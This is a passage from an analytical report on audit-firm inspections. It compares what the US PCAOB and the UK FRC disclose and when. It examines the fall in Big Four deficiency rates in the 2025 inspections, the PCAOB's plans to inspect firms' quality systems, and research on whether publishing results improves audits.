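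The delay also weakened the threat of publicity. Deloitte's reporting problem first appeared in its 2018 inspection, but the PCAOB did not release that criticism until 24 January 2023, as Bloomberg Tax's *Deloitte Cited For Not Disclosing Auditor Financial Ties* (2023) reported. By then, the PCAOB had finished the next three annual inspections and issued its report on the 2021 round, so the publicity came too late to affect what inspectors found in those three. Deloitte still had nine months to address the 2021 criticism, but its efforts did not satisfy the Board.

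The PCAOB is still releasing withheld criticisms, a few firms at a time. It added them to one firm's report on 26 March 2026 (PCAOB, 2026) and to two more on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026). Two other releases in 2026 covered three more reports. These numbers are much lower than the 11 published on one day in 2025. Firms may have become better at fixing problems, but the PCAOB may instead have made fewer criticisms or be taking longer to decide.

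### Why a regulator might keep criticisms secret

Under the American rule, an audit firm can keep a criticism private by fixing the problem. If publication were certain, the firm could argue over the wording or prepare a press statement, but fixing the problem would not prevent publication. If the threat of publication works, the regulator rarely has to publish. A witness before the House Committee on Financial Services called the arrangement "a wonderful discipline", CFO reported, and compared it to telling a child "you have to pass school this year".

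The rule may also make firms franker with their inspectors. To fix a weakness in its culture or training, a firm has to work out what caused it, which may mean admitting more than the inspectors found. The PCAOB expects the firms it inspects annually to send it a preliminary written plan within 60 days of a report with quality-control criticisms. A firm would probably write a more cautious plan if it expected clients and litigants to read the criticism right away. PCAOB staff have found that firms which start talking to them early are better placed to adjust their plans and get a favourable recommendation, though these may simply be the firms that care most about fixing the problem.

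Firms also need time to fix weaknesses. A new system for tracking thousands of people's investments can take more than a year to build. If the criticism were public in the meantime, a company might drop its auditor over a weakness the firm was about to fix, and would pay to change auditors for little benefit. Initial secrecy also makes a later release more informative. If the PCAOB published every criticism immediately, readers couldn't at first tell which firms would act on it and which would do nothing.

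The American record offers only limited support for these arguments. The threat of publicity failed four times in a row to resolve criticisms about personal holdings at Deloitte, and outsiders cannot count the cases in which it worked. Secrecy also did not deter staff at KPMG's American firm from using stolen inspection plans, although they may have been more worried about Part I, which was public anyway. In Britain, the FRC included its review of quality-control procedures in its public 2021/22 report on Deloitte's separate British firm, so a regulator can publish such findings by name and still inspect firms. It is hard to measure whether publication makes British firms more guarded.

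### What the secrecy costs

Companies have to choose auditors while the most useful information is hidden. In December 2022, an audit committee could have read that seven of the 54 Deloitte audits inspected in 2021 had Part I.A deficiencies, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases inspection results for six major firms* reported. Compliance Week reported seven of 31 for Grant Thornton. The committee could not have read that the Grant Thornton inspection had also found fault with how the firm supervised its audits, which could have affected any audit it went on to do for the company. The PCAOB published that criticism 26 months later, without saying whether it was still true.

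A problem can also recur after the Board has accepted a firm's efforts to fix it and kept the criticism secret. Under PCAOB staff guidance, staff may then reject the same kind of remedy the next time. This is sensible, but the public would never learn about the earlier criticism or that the Board had accepted the firm's response. A firm could in principle satisfy the Board several times while the same weakness kept returning.

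The Board also has wide discretion over which remedies to accept, and it decides in private. Thomson Reuters noted that the process can drag on while a firm negotiates them. Some discussion is necessary, because a firm knows better than its inspectors how to change its own procedures. But outsiders cannot check whether the Board demands as much of a Big Four firm as of a small one, or whether a firm gained time by arguing. The releases on Deloitte are evidence that the Board sometimes rejects the largest firms' remedies, but they do not show how often it accepts remedies it should have rejected.

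Firms don't always use every chance to delay publication. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits* reports that after its 2009 inspection, Ernst & Young told the PCAOB it would not ask the SEC to review the Board's decision. It asked the Board to attach a statement from the firm to the released criticisms, and the Board agreed. Attaching a statement seems a fair way to let a firm explain what it has fixed since, and it does not require years of secrecy.

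In their 2026 papers, the staff acknowledge demands for a clearer explanation of what satisfies the Board. They suggest publishing case studies, holding a call with the firm within a month of the report, and giving informal feedback on its plans during the year. They also propose tracking how long decisions take. The Board has not endorsed any of this, and most of it would help firms more than investors. Investors would also benefit from a yearly count of how many criticisms were made, how many the Board accepted as fixed, how many it did not, and how many were still undecided. Publishing this count would probably be lawful, since it would not reveal the criticisms of any firm, and it would show whether the threat of publicity usually gets firms to fix the problems.

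### What each country discloses

The UK publishes more about firms' quality systems, and does so sooner. The US gives the public more detail about weak audits but tells the audited companies less. The US times below for individual audits and firm-level results come from the staff's worked timetable.

| Kind of finding | United Kingdom (FRC) | United States (PCAOB) |
|---|---|---|
| Result for a named company's audit | The audit firm and the audit committee chair get a report with a grade after the inspection. The public gets a quarterly list of inspected audits without grades. | The audit firm, the SEC and state regulators get the report. The public gets the Part I findings without the company's name, about 18 months after the year-end. The auditor need not tell the audit committee. |
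| Firm-level results | The public gets the number of positive results at each of the six largest firms once a year, roughly 14 to 25 months after the year-ends. The FRC pools the figures for other firms. | The public gets the number of audits with Part I.A deficiencies at each inspected firm, about 18 months after the year-end. There are no grades. |
| Criticisms of a firm's quality system | The public gets the main criticisms of each of the six largest firms in the same annual review, and a short summary for each of the next six. Detailed action plans stay private. | The firm, the SEC and state regulators get them with the report. The public gets them only if the firm fails to satisfy the Board within 12 months. In the February 2025 release, they came out 27 to 35 months after the report. |
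| Enforcement decisions | The public can learn the names of the firm, the partner and the company when the FRC announces a sanction. The FRC deals with some cases privately. | Disciplinary proceedings stay confidential until the firm has exhausted its appeals to the SEC, which can take years. |

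## The US results of August 2026 and what outsiders could not check

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the six largest American audit firms. At the Big Four, 8% of the inspected audits had a Part I.A deficiency, down from 20% the year before. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. A former PCAOB lawyer has since asked whether the firms improved that much or their regulator became more lenient. Most of the records needed to answer this question are confidential.

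### Three years of results

Each entry in this table shows how many of the inspected audits had a Part I.A deficiency. The Big Four figures come from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and its report on Deloitte. The BDO and Grant Thornton figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

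| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
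| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

Over a longer period, 8% looks less strange. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) puts the Big Four's combined rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. EY's rate has also moved this far before, in the other direction. Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* reported that EY had deficiencies in 12 of 56 audits in one year's report and 25 of 54 in the next.

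### Kramer's suspicion

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, set out his doubts in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. He accepts that the firms had been getting better, but he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% on the trend since 2023. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together.

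Kramer also found the dates of the reports odd. The previous year, all the Big Four reports had the same February date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. It is hard to see why the two members who had joined the Board in February could approve two reports in May but needed until late July for EY's, even if they needed time to learn the job. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that firms objected to findings and got some of them removed.

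The PCAOB was under pressure. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a measure to abolish it, which failed in the Senate, and in July its chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The SEC later replaced all but one of the Board's members and approved a 2026 budget 9.4% below the previous year's, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY. His chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of any decision on EY's report. These connections justify asking, but they are not evidence that anyone interfered.

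### How a firm can get a finding removed

An audit firm can object to a draft report within 30 days and later ask the SEC to review the final version. The Board can change a draft for any reason, but the SEC can overturn a finding only if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In July 2026 King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors in these disputes, told them in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) that "there has never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. That advice is partly an advertisement, but it shows how lawyers interpreted the change of leadership.

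Outsiders can usually tell that the SEC is reviewing a finding, because the PCAOB publishes the report with the disputed passage blacked out. King & Spalding cite a PCAOB report on a small audit firm that was reissued with a passage permanently blacked out, which suggests that the firm won. They advise audit firms to ask the SEC to have even these black marks removed, so that clients will not ask what the finding was.

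No blacked-out reports on the Big Four appeared in 2026, so Kramer thinks the Board is more likely than the SEC to have intervened. The timing supports him, because the PCAOB published EY's report 22 days after its date, while the SEC can take 30 days to accept a case and another 75 to decide it.

When the PCAOB itself drops a finding from a draft report, outsiders cannot tell. If the firm asks, the PCAOB routinely keeps confidential any part of the firm's response that discusses the dropped finding.

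Kramer's point about delay is weaker than his point about the separate dates, because publishing in August 2026 was not unusually late by earlier standards. He compares it with March 2025, when the PCAOB published its reports in record time, five months sooner than the year before.

### What the odds do and do not rule out

EY's result is easy to check. Over the two years, inspectors read 128 of its audits and found 21 deficient. If those 128 audits were split at random into two groups of 64, the second group would contain three or fewer of the deficient ones about one time in 3,600. A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in 1,800. Kramer's 1 in 6,000 is close to what a common approximation gives when only falls are counted. EY also had the largest fall of the four firms. Multiplying the 1 in 1,800 chance by four to allow for that gives about 1 in 450,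 so luck is still a poor explanation.

The evidence is much weaker without EY. The other three firms' combined rate fell from 17% to 9%, and a change that large would happen by chance two or three times in a hundred.

All these calculations wrongly assume that the audits inspected in both years are comparable random samples of a firm's work. Of the 64 EY audits inspected each year, inspectors picked 48 for risk and only 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four to look at topical issues. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative and that results may not be comparable from year to year. If the audits picked for risk in 2025 were easier than those in 2024, the rate could have fallen sharply even if EY's auditors were no better. The odds would also be the same whether the firm had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient. Kramer says only that something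 specific must have changed.

The random picks would be a fairer test, but there are too few. Across the Big Four, five of the 63 audits that inspectors did not pick for risk were deficient in 2024, and one of 64 in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Better audits, easier audits or a higher bar

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which included using more AI and redesigning work so that teams concentrate on difficult judgements, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A firm would be expected to say this, and better evidence of the improvement is that people were reporting it before the new Board took office. In September 2025 George Botic, then acting chair, told the PCAOB's investor advisers that deficiency rates at the six largest firms were coming down again. A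 week later EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025).

A rate below 10% means at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final report listed three. If EY based its forecast on what inspectors had written by then, later objections removed at most three audits from the list. A fall from 18 to six would happen by chance only about 1 time in 86. But EY may have already assumed that some objections would succeed. The SEC had also forced out the previous chair by then, which could have made inspectors more cautious.

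Kramer finds it hard to believe that all four firms improved so much at once, but a common cause could explain it. When rates fell in 2024, PCAOB staff suggested that firms had required more face-to-face work, trained staff better and improved supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four, also improved in 2025. The PCAOB published no such explanation in 2026, and its announcement only listed the six reports by date.

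The firms may also have improved mainly the audits that inspectors were likely to read. Logothetis said in April that firms work out which risky clients the PCAOB might pick and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). If so, the improvement was real but covered fewer audits than the published rate suggests.

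A change in selection seems less likely to explain the fall. The number of audits that inspectors selected by each method barely changed between the two years, and they kept examining the areas where they usually find problems. They examined revenue in 179 Big Four audits in 2024 and found deficiencies there in 20. In 2025 they examined it in 185 and found deficiencies in eight. However, the companies whose audits they inspected in 2025 may have been simpler.

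The possibility that inspectors raised the threshold for reporting a finding is harder to rule out. Firms have argued privately that rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors had begun citing minor errors, according to a news report on the accountancy site CAalley. If so, returning to the old threshold would lower rates whether or not audits improved. In December 2025, while the reports were still being prepared, the SEC's chief accountant said that a fresh look at inspections could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings".

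The largest change was in findings about companies' internal controls. In the deficiencies it reported at the Big Four, the PCAOB cited its standard on auditing those controls 105 times in 2024 and 27 times in 2025. At EY the number fell from 54 to four. Outsiders cannot tell from these counts whether EY learned to test controls properly or inspectors became less strict about such testing.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, credited the firms with "meaningful progress" but warned against comparing years or firms. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also noted that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms led a company to restate its accounts. That finding does not help explain why the number of deficient audits fell by half.

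Much of the fall is probably real improvement, given how early Botic and EY reported it. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the Board also removed findings it should have kept.

### Who could find out

Several confidential records would narrow the possibilities:

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it, apart from the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Comment forms, in which inspectors set out each suspected deficiency | Whether inspectors themselves raised fewer problems in 2025 | The audit firm |
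| Draft report and the firm's response | Which findings the Board dropped, and what the firm had argued | The audit firm |
| Requests for SEC review, and the decisions | Whether the SEC overturned any findings | The audit firm and the SEC |
| Risk assessments used to select audits | Whether the 2025 selection was easier | Perhaps only the SEC, as the PCAOB's overseer |

If inspectors raised as many serious problems in their comment forms as in 2024, the Board or the SEC must have removed many of them later. If they raised far fewer, either the audits were better or easier, or the inspectors had become less strict. The PCAOB could test whether inspectors had become less strict by giving some of its 2024 files to inspectors who did not know the original results and comparing the findings.

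Among outsiders, audit committees have the best chance of seeing these records. The PCAOB has said that nothing in the Act or its own rules stops a firm from discussing confidential findings with its clients' audit committees. Kramer suggests that committees ask whether the draft report differed from the final one, and request the comment forms for any finding that was removed. He also argues that a New York Stock Exchange rule already requires listed companies' committees to get a yearly report from their auditor on material issues that regulators have raised. A firm may resist, but a committee has some leverage if it can replace the auditor. Shareholders would still not learn of the findings unless the committee chose to tell them.

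Congress could ask for the inspection records on the public's behalf. The Act makes them confidential except when someone presents them "in connection with a public proceeding", and Kramer thinks a congressional hearing would count. No court has decided whether it would. The same confidentiality may prevent the PCAOB from defending its decision to drop findings, even if every one of them was mistaken.

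It is reasonable for firms to challenge findings, because inspectors make mistakes and some drafts should change as a result. But a published rate is only as reliable as the decisions about which findings to keep, and readers who cannot examine those decisions have to trust the people who make them. Most readers probably do in ordinary years, but a large change in results just after a change of leadership makes that much harder.

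Outsiders in Britain can check the results a little more easily, because audit committee chairs receive the grades. If the FRC publishes 19 positive results out of 20 for a firm, the 20 chairs between them know whether that is true. But the FRC does not appear to publish how many findings it drops or downgrades after discussing them with the audit firm. If firms persuaded it to downgrade key findings, its published percentages would improve in the same unexplained way. Both regulators could reduce suspicion by publishing a yearly count of the findings they changed after firms objected, with the general reasons.

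### QC 1000 and the plan to inspect systems

The PCAOB may soon change what it inspects, which would make results even harder to compare over time. In May 2026 it set up the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers. PCAOB staff wrote the remediation papers for the council, and also gave it slides on a new kind of inspection and a mock-up of a new report. The Board has not approved any of these staff ideas. On 9 September Logothetis still described inspections focused on quality control as a "proposed strategic goal".

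The plan depends on QC 1000, a quality-control standard that the PCAOB adopted in 2024 and that is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. It requires an audit firm to identify what could go wrong in its audits, design a system to deal with those risks, and evaluate the system every year. Inspectors could then start from the firm's own evaluation and test whether it is right.

Logothetis compares this to aviation. He says the regulator reassures passengers by checking how an airline recruits and trains staff and maintains its planes, not by inspecting 30 or 55 of its 1,000 planes. The comparison supports inspecting audit firms' systems, as the FRC has also begun to do. But everyone learns about a plane crash, so an aviation regulator soon finds out if an airline's system has failed, while a bad audit may never be discovered.

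The Board amended QC 1000 in September, subject to the SEC's approval. PCAOB (2026) announced that, among other changes, firms could choose the date of their yearly evaluation. It also said it would drop a requirement for each firm that audits more than 100 public companies to appoint at least one independent person from outside the firm to assess its judgements about its own quality control system. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reported that the Board voted unanimously and that the SEC was likely to approve the changes.

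Firms had complained that qualified reviewers were hard to find. The PCAOB's investor advisers wanted to keep the role, arguing that independent challenge was critical and that the Board had overestimated the cost. Logothetis replied that the reviewer would not reliably resist commercial pressure, because the firm would choose and pay that person and could remove them. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to company auditors, whom their clients also choose and pay. Congress responded to that problem by keeping the audits and having auditors inspected. Botic voted for the amendments but regretted losing the reviewer entirely. The Board had considered keeping the role for the five firms with more than 500 public company clients, and he doubted that the cost would be significant for them.

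### What new inspection reports might contain

Under the PCAOB staff's proposals, the number of audits inspected would depend on how risky the firm seemed. For a lower-risk firm inspected every year, the staff's slides suggest 10 to 25 audits, plus some targeted audits and extra ones to test particular controls. For a higher-risk firm, the range is 25 to 60. Inspectors could also rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own testing.

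As in Britain, smaller samples would make the published rates less precise. EY had three deficient audits out of 64, so the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 2% to 13%, if one treats the sample as random. With one out of 20, the rate would still be about 5%, but the interval would run from 1% to 24%. The PCAOB currently inspects about the same number of audits at each of the Big Four. If those numbers began to differ, readers could guess which firms it considered risky.

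The staff would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a scale of three levels:

- **Audit failure / not independent:** the auditor needs to do more work to support its opinion, or may not be capable of impartial judgement.
- **Improvement required:** there is a significant deficiency or breach of the rules, but no audit failure. If the deficiency is in the audit work, the rest of the evidence makes a material error unlikely.
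- **No or limited improvement required:** there is no deficiency, or none that is significant.

This is closer to the FRC's grades, and it would separate bad audits from merely flawed ones. Readers would also learn about significant weaknesses in audit evidence that current reports leave out. But the reports would drop some minor findings and, it seems, breaches of the independence rules that firms found themselves. EY reported 105 possible breaches of this kind in its latest inspection. The PCAOB cautions that a high number may partly reflect better monitoring, so the total is little help in judging whether EY is worse than its rivals, but an audit committee would still want to know that 36 of the possible breaches involved a member of an audit team with an investment in a client.

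Inspectors would rate weaknesses in a firm's quality system on a similar scale, based on how severe and widespread they are. Those ratings would stay private at first under the 12-month rule, but the public part of the report would include the firm's published conclusion about its own system. For at least a year, readers would see that conclusion without the inspectors' criticisms.

Results on the new scale would also not be comparable with the series Kramer relied on. Some audits that now count as having a Part I.A deficiency would move to the middle level, so the share at the top level, "audit failure", would be lower even if inspectors found the same problems. If half of the 20 deficient Big Four audits moved down, for example, an 8% deficiency rate would become a 4% "audit failure" rate. The PCAOB could prevent confusion by classifying one year's audits on both scales and publishing both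 sets of figures.

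## What studies find when inspection results are published

The records of BDO, Forvis Mazars and KPMG do not establish what effect publication had, but academic researchers have compared larger numbers of audit firms, companies and countries. Their work bears on three separate questions: whether anyone uses the published results, whether inspection improves audits, and whether publishing the results improves audits further. American studies offer useful evidence on the first two. Evidence on the third is weak everywhere, and UK evidence is thin on all three.

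### What clients learned from peer reviews and from PCAOB reports

The peer reviews that American audit firms carried out on each other were less independent than PCAOB inspections, but they gave the public more information. Each review gave an overall opinion on the firm, either unmodified (favourable), modified or adverse, and listed weaknesses in both its audits and its quality control. The public part of a PCAOB report has no overall opinion and leaves out the quality-control criticisms. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) examines whether companies therefore learned less about audit firms after the PCAOB took over.

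They collected 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007 and 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007. For each report, they counted the public company clients that the firm gained and lost over the next 12 months. They excluded cases where the auditor resigned, because resignations are weak evidence of what clients thought. If clients believed the reports, firms with bad ones should have lost business.

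| Type of report | Reports | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: favourable, no weaknesses | 1,018 | 17% | 8% |
| Peer review: favourable, some weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Peer review: modified or adverse | 64 | 6% | 27% |
| PCAOB: no weaknesses | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB: one weakness | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB: several weaknesses | 149 | 32% | 34% |

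Clients seem to have taken notice of peer reviews, but there was no clear pattern after PCAOB reports. Firms with several weaknesses were more likely both to lose and to gain clients, probably because they tended to be larger, with more clients coming and going. The result did not change after allowing for the size of the firm, lawsuits against it and the seriousness of the weaknesses.

Lennox and Pittman also found that quality-control weaknesses reported in peer reviews were more strongly associated with losing clients than weaknesses in audits were, by a factor of about two to three and a half depending on the model. They concluded that clients ignored PCAOB reports because the reports lacked quality-control findings and an overall opinion.

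That conclusion is plausible but indirect, because the study had no data on how clients would have reacted to a PCAOB report that included the missing parts. The comparison also favours peer reviews, because only 3% of them were modified or adverse, while 27% of PCAOB reports listed several weaknesses, and clients would probably react more to a rare condemnation than to a common criticism. The PCAOB reports may also have had some effect. On average, firms with several weaknesses did worse than firms with none, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twelve.

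The study is also old, and most of the firms it covered were very small. The median firm in the PCAOB sample had three public company clients, and only ten of the 545 reports were on Big Four firms. The PCAOB did not then disclose how many audits it had inspected at the largest firms, so readers could not calculate a deficiency rate. It has disclosed the number since its 2010 inspections, according to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015). Clients may make more use of the newer reports.

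Peer reviews were informative even though firms chose their own reviewers and visibly abused the choice. Eighteen of the 26 firms whose previous opinion was modified or adverse changed reviewer before the next review, compared with about a third of the other firms. Still, the PCAOB seems to have relied on the reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12% had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 and 2007.

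### How clients reacted to later disclosures

When the PCAOB releases its criticisms of a firm's quality control, clients get some of the information that Lennox and Pittman thought was missing. Earlier research had found that companies treated a release as news about the firm's quality, but Victoravich, DeLisle and Buslepp (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found that clients appeared to know beforehand what the criticisms were and whether the firm could deal with them. Clients could have learned this from the firms, which are allowed to discuss confidential findings with them. If the 2018 finding is right, the 12-month rule keeps the criticisms from investors and prospective clients more effectively than from existing clients, and studies that look for a reaction on the release date will underestimate how much clients care.

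*No news is bad news* (2018) examined the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. It found that after the PCAOB published its criticisms of a firm, the firm's audit fees fell, which suggests damage to its reputation, while its audit quality rose. But few firms are inspected annually, and the PCAOB publishes these criticisms only when a firm has failed to satisfy it. The audits may have improved because the PCAOB kept pressing the firms, and might have improved without any publicity.

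The British evidence on clients comes mainly from Yuan's *Cost and Informativeness of Regulatory Reports* (2021), a study of the FRC's reports on named firms. Using data up to April 2016, Yuan compared each audit firm's share of low grades with what its clients paid and whether they changed auditor. Clients of firms with a larger share of low grades paid significantly more, but Yuan found no evidence that they were more likely to leave. The link between low grades and higher fees was concentrated among clients of the Big Four.

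The higher fees in the British study probably paid for extra work to meet the FRC's requirements. Fees fell in the American study, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because a fee can rise when the auditor does more work and fall when the auditor's reputation suffers. Fees are therefore a poor measure of either work or reputation.

Yuan's result on switching is weaker than it seems, because large British companies rarely change auditor. In one version of the data, used to predict later switches from earlier grades, only one company changed auditor. A study with so few switches could easily miss a real effect. Still, the finding is consistent with BDO keeping its larger clients through years of public criticism. It is also hard to reconcile with the FRC's (2026) claim that its latest review "equips investors and audit committees to make better decisions".

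Companies react to some bad news about auditors. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, found that clients left KPMG's American firm at a higher rate after the public learned that its staff had obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans. That scandal was evidence about honesty, which a deficiency rate doesn't measure. Some evidence suggests that clients also respond to the worst ordinary findings. Abbott, Buslepp and Notbohm (2018), in *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report*, cite earlier work in which clients of smaller auditors used reports that had found breaches of accounting rules in the audited accounts. Lennox and Pittman had looked for the same reaction and not found it.

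### Other readers and other uses

An audit committee can use an inspection report without changing auditor, for example by asking the partner harder questions. The studies of clients and fees would not detect this.

The limited evidence suggests that audit committees are not keen readers of inspection reports. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said their clients had little interest in the details of the reports and saw little value in the findings. Auditors have a reason to play down reports that criticise them, but most of the audit committee chairs the PCAOB spoke to were satisfied with their auditors' service, scepticism and judgement, according to *Audit Committee Perspectives on Audit Quality and Assessment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). Satisfied chairs have little reason to search a report for problems. Committees also hear repeatedly that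 the reports are a poor guide. NACD, the American association for company directors, tells them that deficiency rates are not representative, so some of their indifference may be sensible.

Nathan Lundstrom of the University of Kansas, a former auditor, concluded that disclosing PCAOB findings increases audit firms' exposure to lawsuits, as reported in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). Publication can therefore cost a firm money even if no client reads the report. This supports the argument that publicity gives firms a reason to fight findings. Publicity may also give them a reason to do better audits, and the extra lawsuits do not show which effect is larger.

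There is fairly good evidence that routine inspection results seldom make companies change auditor. Little is known about whether audit committees use the results in less visible ways, or whether shareholders use them when voting on an auditor's appointment.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Inspection could improve audits even if nobody outside the firm read the results. This is hard to test in the United States because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits public companies, so there is no uninspected group to compare. DeFond and Lennox instead compared firms that inspectors had criticised more with firms they had criticised less.

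DeFond and Lennox studied audits of internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor who finds a material weakness in those checks must give an adverse opinion on them. These opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on internal control audits. DeFond and Lennox measured the share of each audit firm's inspected audits that had a deficiency in this work, then used company reports for 2010 to 2013 to check how often the firm gave adverse opinions afterwards. They accounted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

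Firms with more deficiencies later gave more adverse opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm with a low deficiency rate (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for a firm with a high one (the 90th percentile).

DeFond and Lennox give three reasons to doubt that auditors simply became quicker to criticise their clients to protect themselves. First, the additional adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts contained material misstatements. Second, audit fees rose, which suggests more work, though the rise was statistically significant only at the firms with annual inspections. Third, inspectors had criticised the testing but had never criticised a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion, so giving more adverse opinions would not by itself have led to a better inspection report.

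This is good evidence that auditors fix what inspectors criticise, but it does not show that they improved work that inspectors were not concentrating on. It also does not separate the effect of inspection from the effect of publicity, because the PCAOB told each firm about its deficiencies privately and then published them.

Foreign audit firms offer a more natural comparison. The PCAOB inspects them only if they are registered with it and have clients listed in the United States, so researchers can compare them with similar firms that it does not inspect. Lamoreaux and others have made this comparison, and their results support the view that inspection improves audits. But the PCAOB also publishes reports on the foreign firms it inspects, so here too the two groups differ in both inspection and publication.

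Investors also seem to trust accounts more under public oversight. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) compares companies that came under the PCAOB's regime at different times, depending on their year-ends and their auditors. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under the regime, and trading reacted more to annual reports. This is encouraging, though investors could trust the figures more even if the audits had not become much better.

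Outside the United States, the evidence is less clear. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen and colleagues, 2026) compared countries over 20 years, before and after they set up public oversight bodies. It found some evidence of better audits, but the results varied with the measure of quality and the research design.

### The difficulty of measuring a good audit from outside

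Nearly all of this research has to infer the quality of an audit from public information, such as whether the company later corrected its accounts, whether its profit was suspiciously just above zero, or whether the auditor warned that it might not survive (a going-concern opinion). In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia tested these measures against the PCAOB's private records of which audits the inspectors read and which of those had Part I deficiencies.

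Aobdia's sample contained 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% had a deficiency. Some of the public measures helped identify deficient audits. Inspectors were about 11 percentage points more likely to have found a deficiency if the company later restated its accounts, and about seven points more likely if its profit was at or just above zero. But all the measures together explained only between 6% and 15% of the variation in deficiencies. Audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient, although researchers have often counted such opinions as a sign of careful auditing.

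Inspectors read only parts of an audit, so the public measures may be somewhat better than this suggests. Even so, a study that uses them may miss a real improvement, and a study that counts going-concern opinions as a sign of quality may report an improvement that did not happen.

### Audits after an FRC inspection

Unlike the PCAOB, the FRC names the companies whose audits it has inspected, so British researchers can follow particular audits after an inspection. Recent work that does so is mostly discouraging for the FRC.

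Ai, Livne and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the FRC Audit Inspection Program on Audit Effort*, measured effort by the fee, the risks the auditor reported, and materiality, the size of error the auditor thinks would matter to a reader. A lower materiality threshold generally means more testing. They first compared companies in sectors the FRC had announced as priorities with companies in other sectors, and found no sign that auditors worked harder because an inspection had become more likely. They then looked at audits the FRC had inspected. On average, effort did not rise after the inspection, and the quality of the companies' reporting did not generally improve. The exception was large companies in priority sectors whose auditors put in more effort.

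These findings are not settled. *Essays on Audit Effort and Pricing* (Ai, 2025), a doctoral thesis completed about two months later, includes an essay on the same subject in which fees do rise after an inspection. *FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment*, which covers listed UK companies from 2017 to 2022, found that auditors lowered their materiality thresholds after an inspection. Auditors in the same office who had not been inspected did the same, which suggests that the lessons spread. But audit quality did not improve, and the study calls the change "symbolic compliance". That may be too harsh, because outsiders can measure little of an audit's quality.

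A more basic problem is that the FRC keeps individual grades private, so researchers have to average over all inspected audits and cannot separate those that got grade 1 from those that got grade 4. An auditor with a grade 1 has no reason to change anything. If a quarter of inspected audits got a low grade, and those auditors then did 8% more work while the rest did the same as before, the average increase would be 2%, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The FRC also tends to pick companies in some difficulty, whose audit fees might change for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

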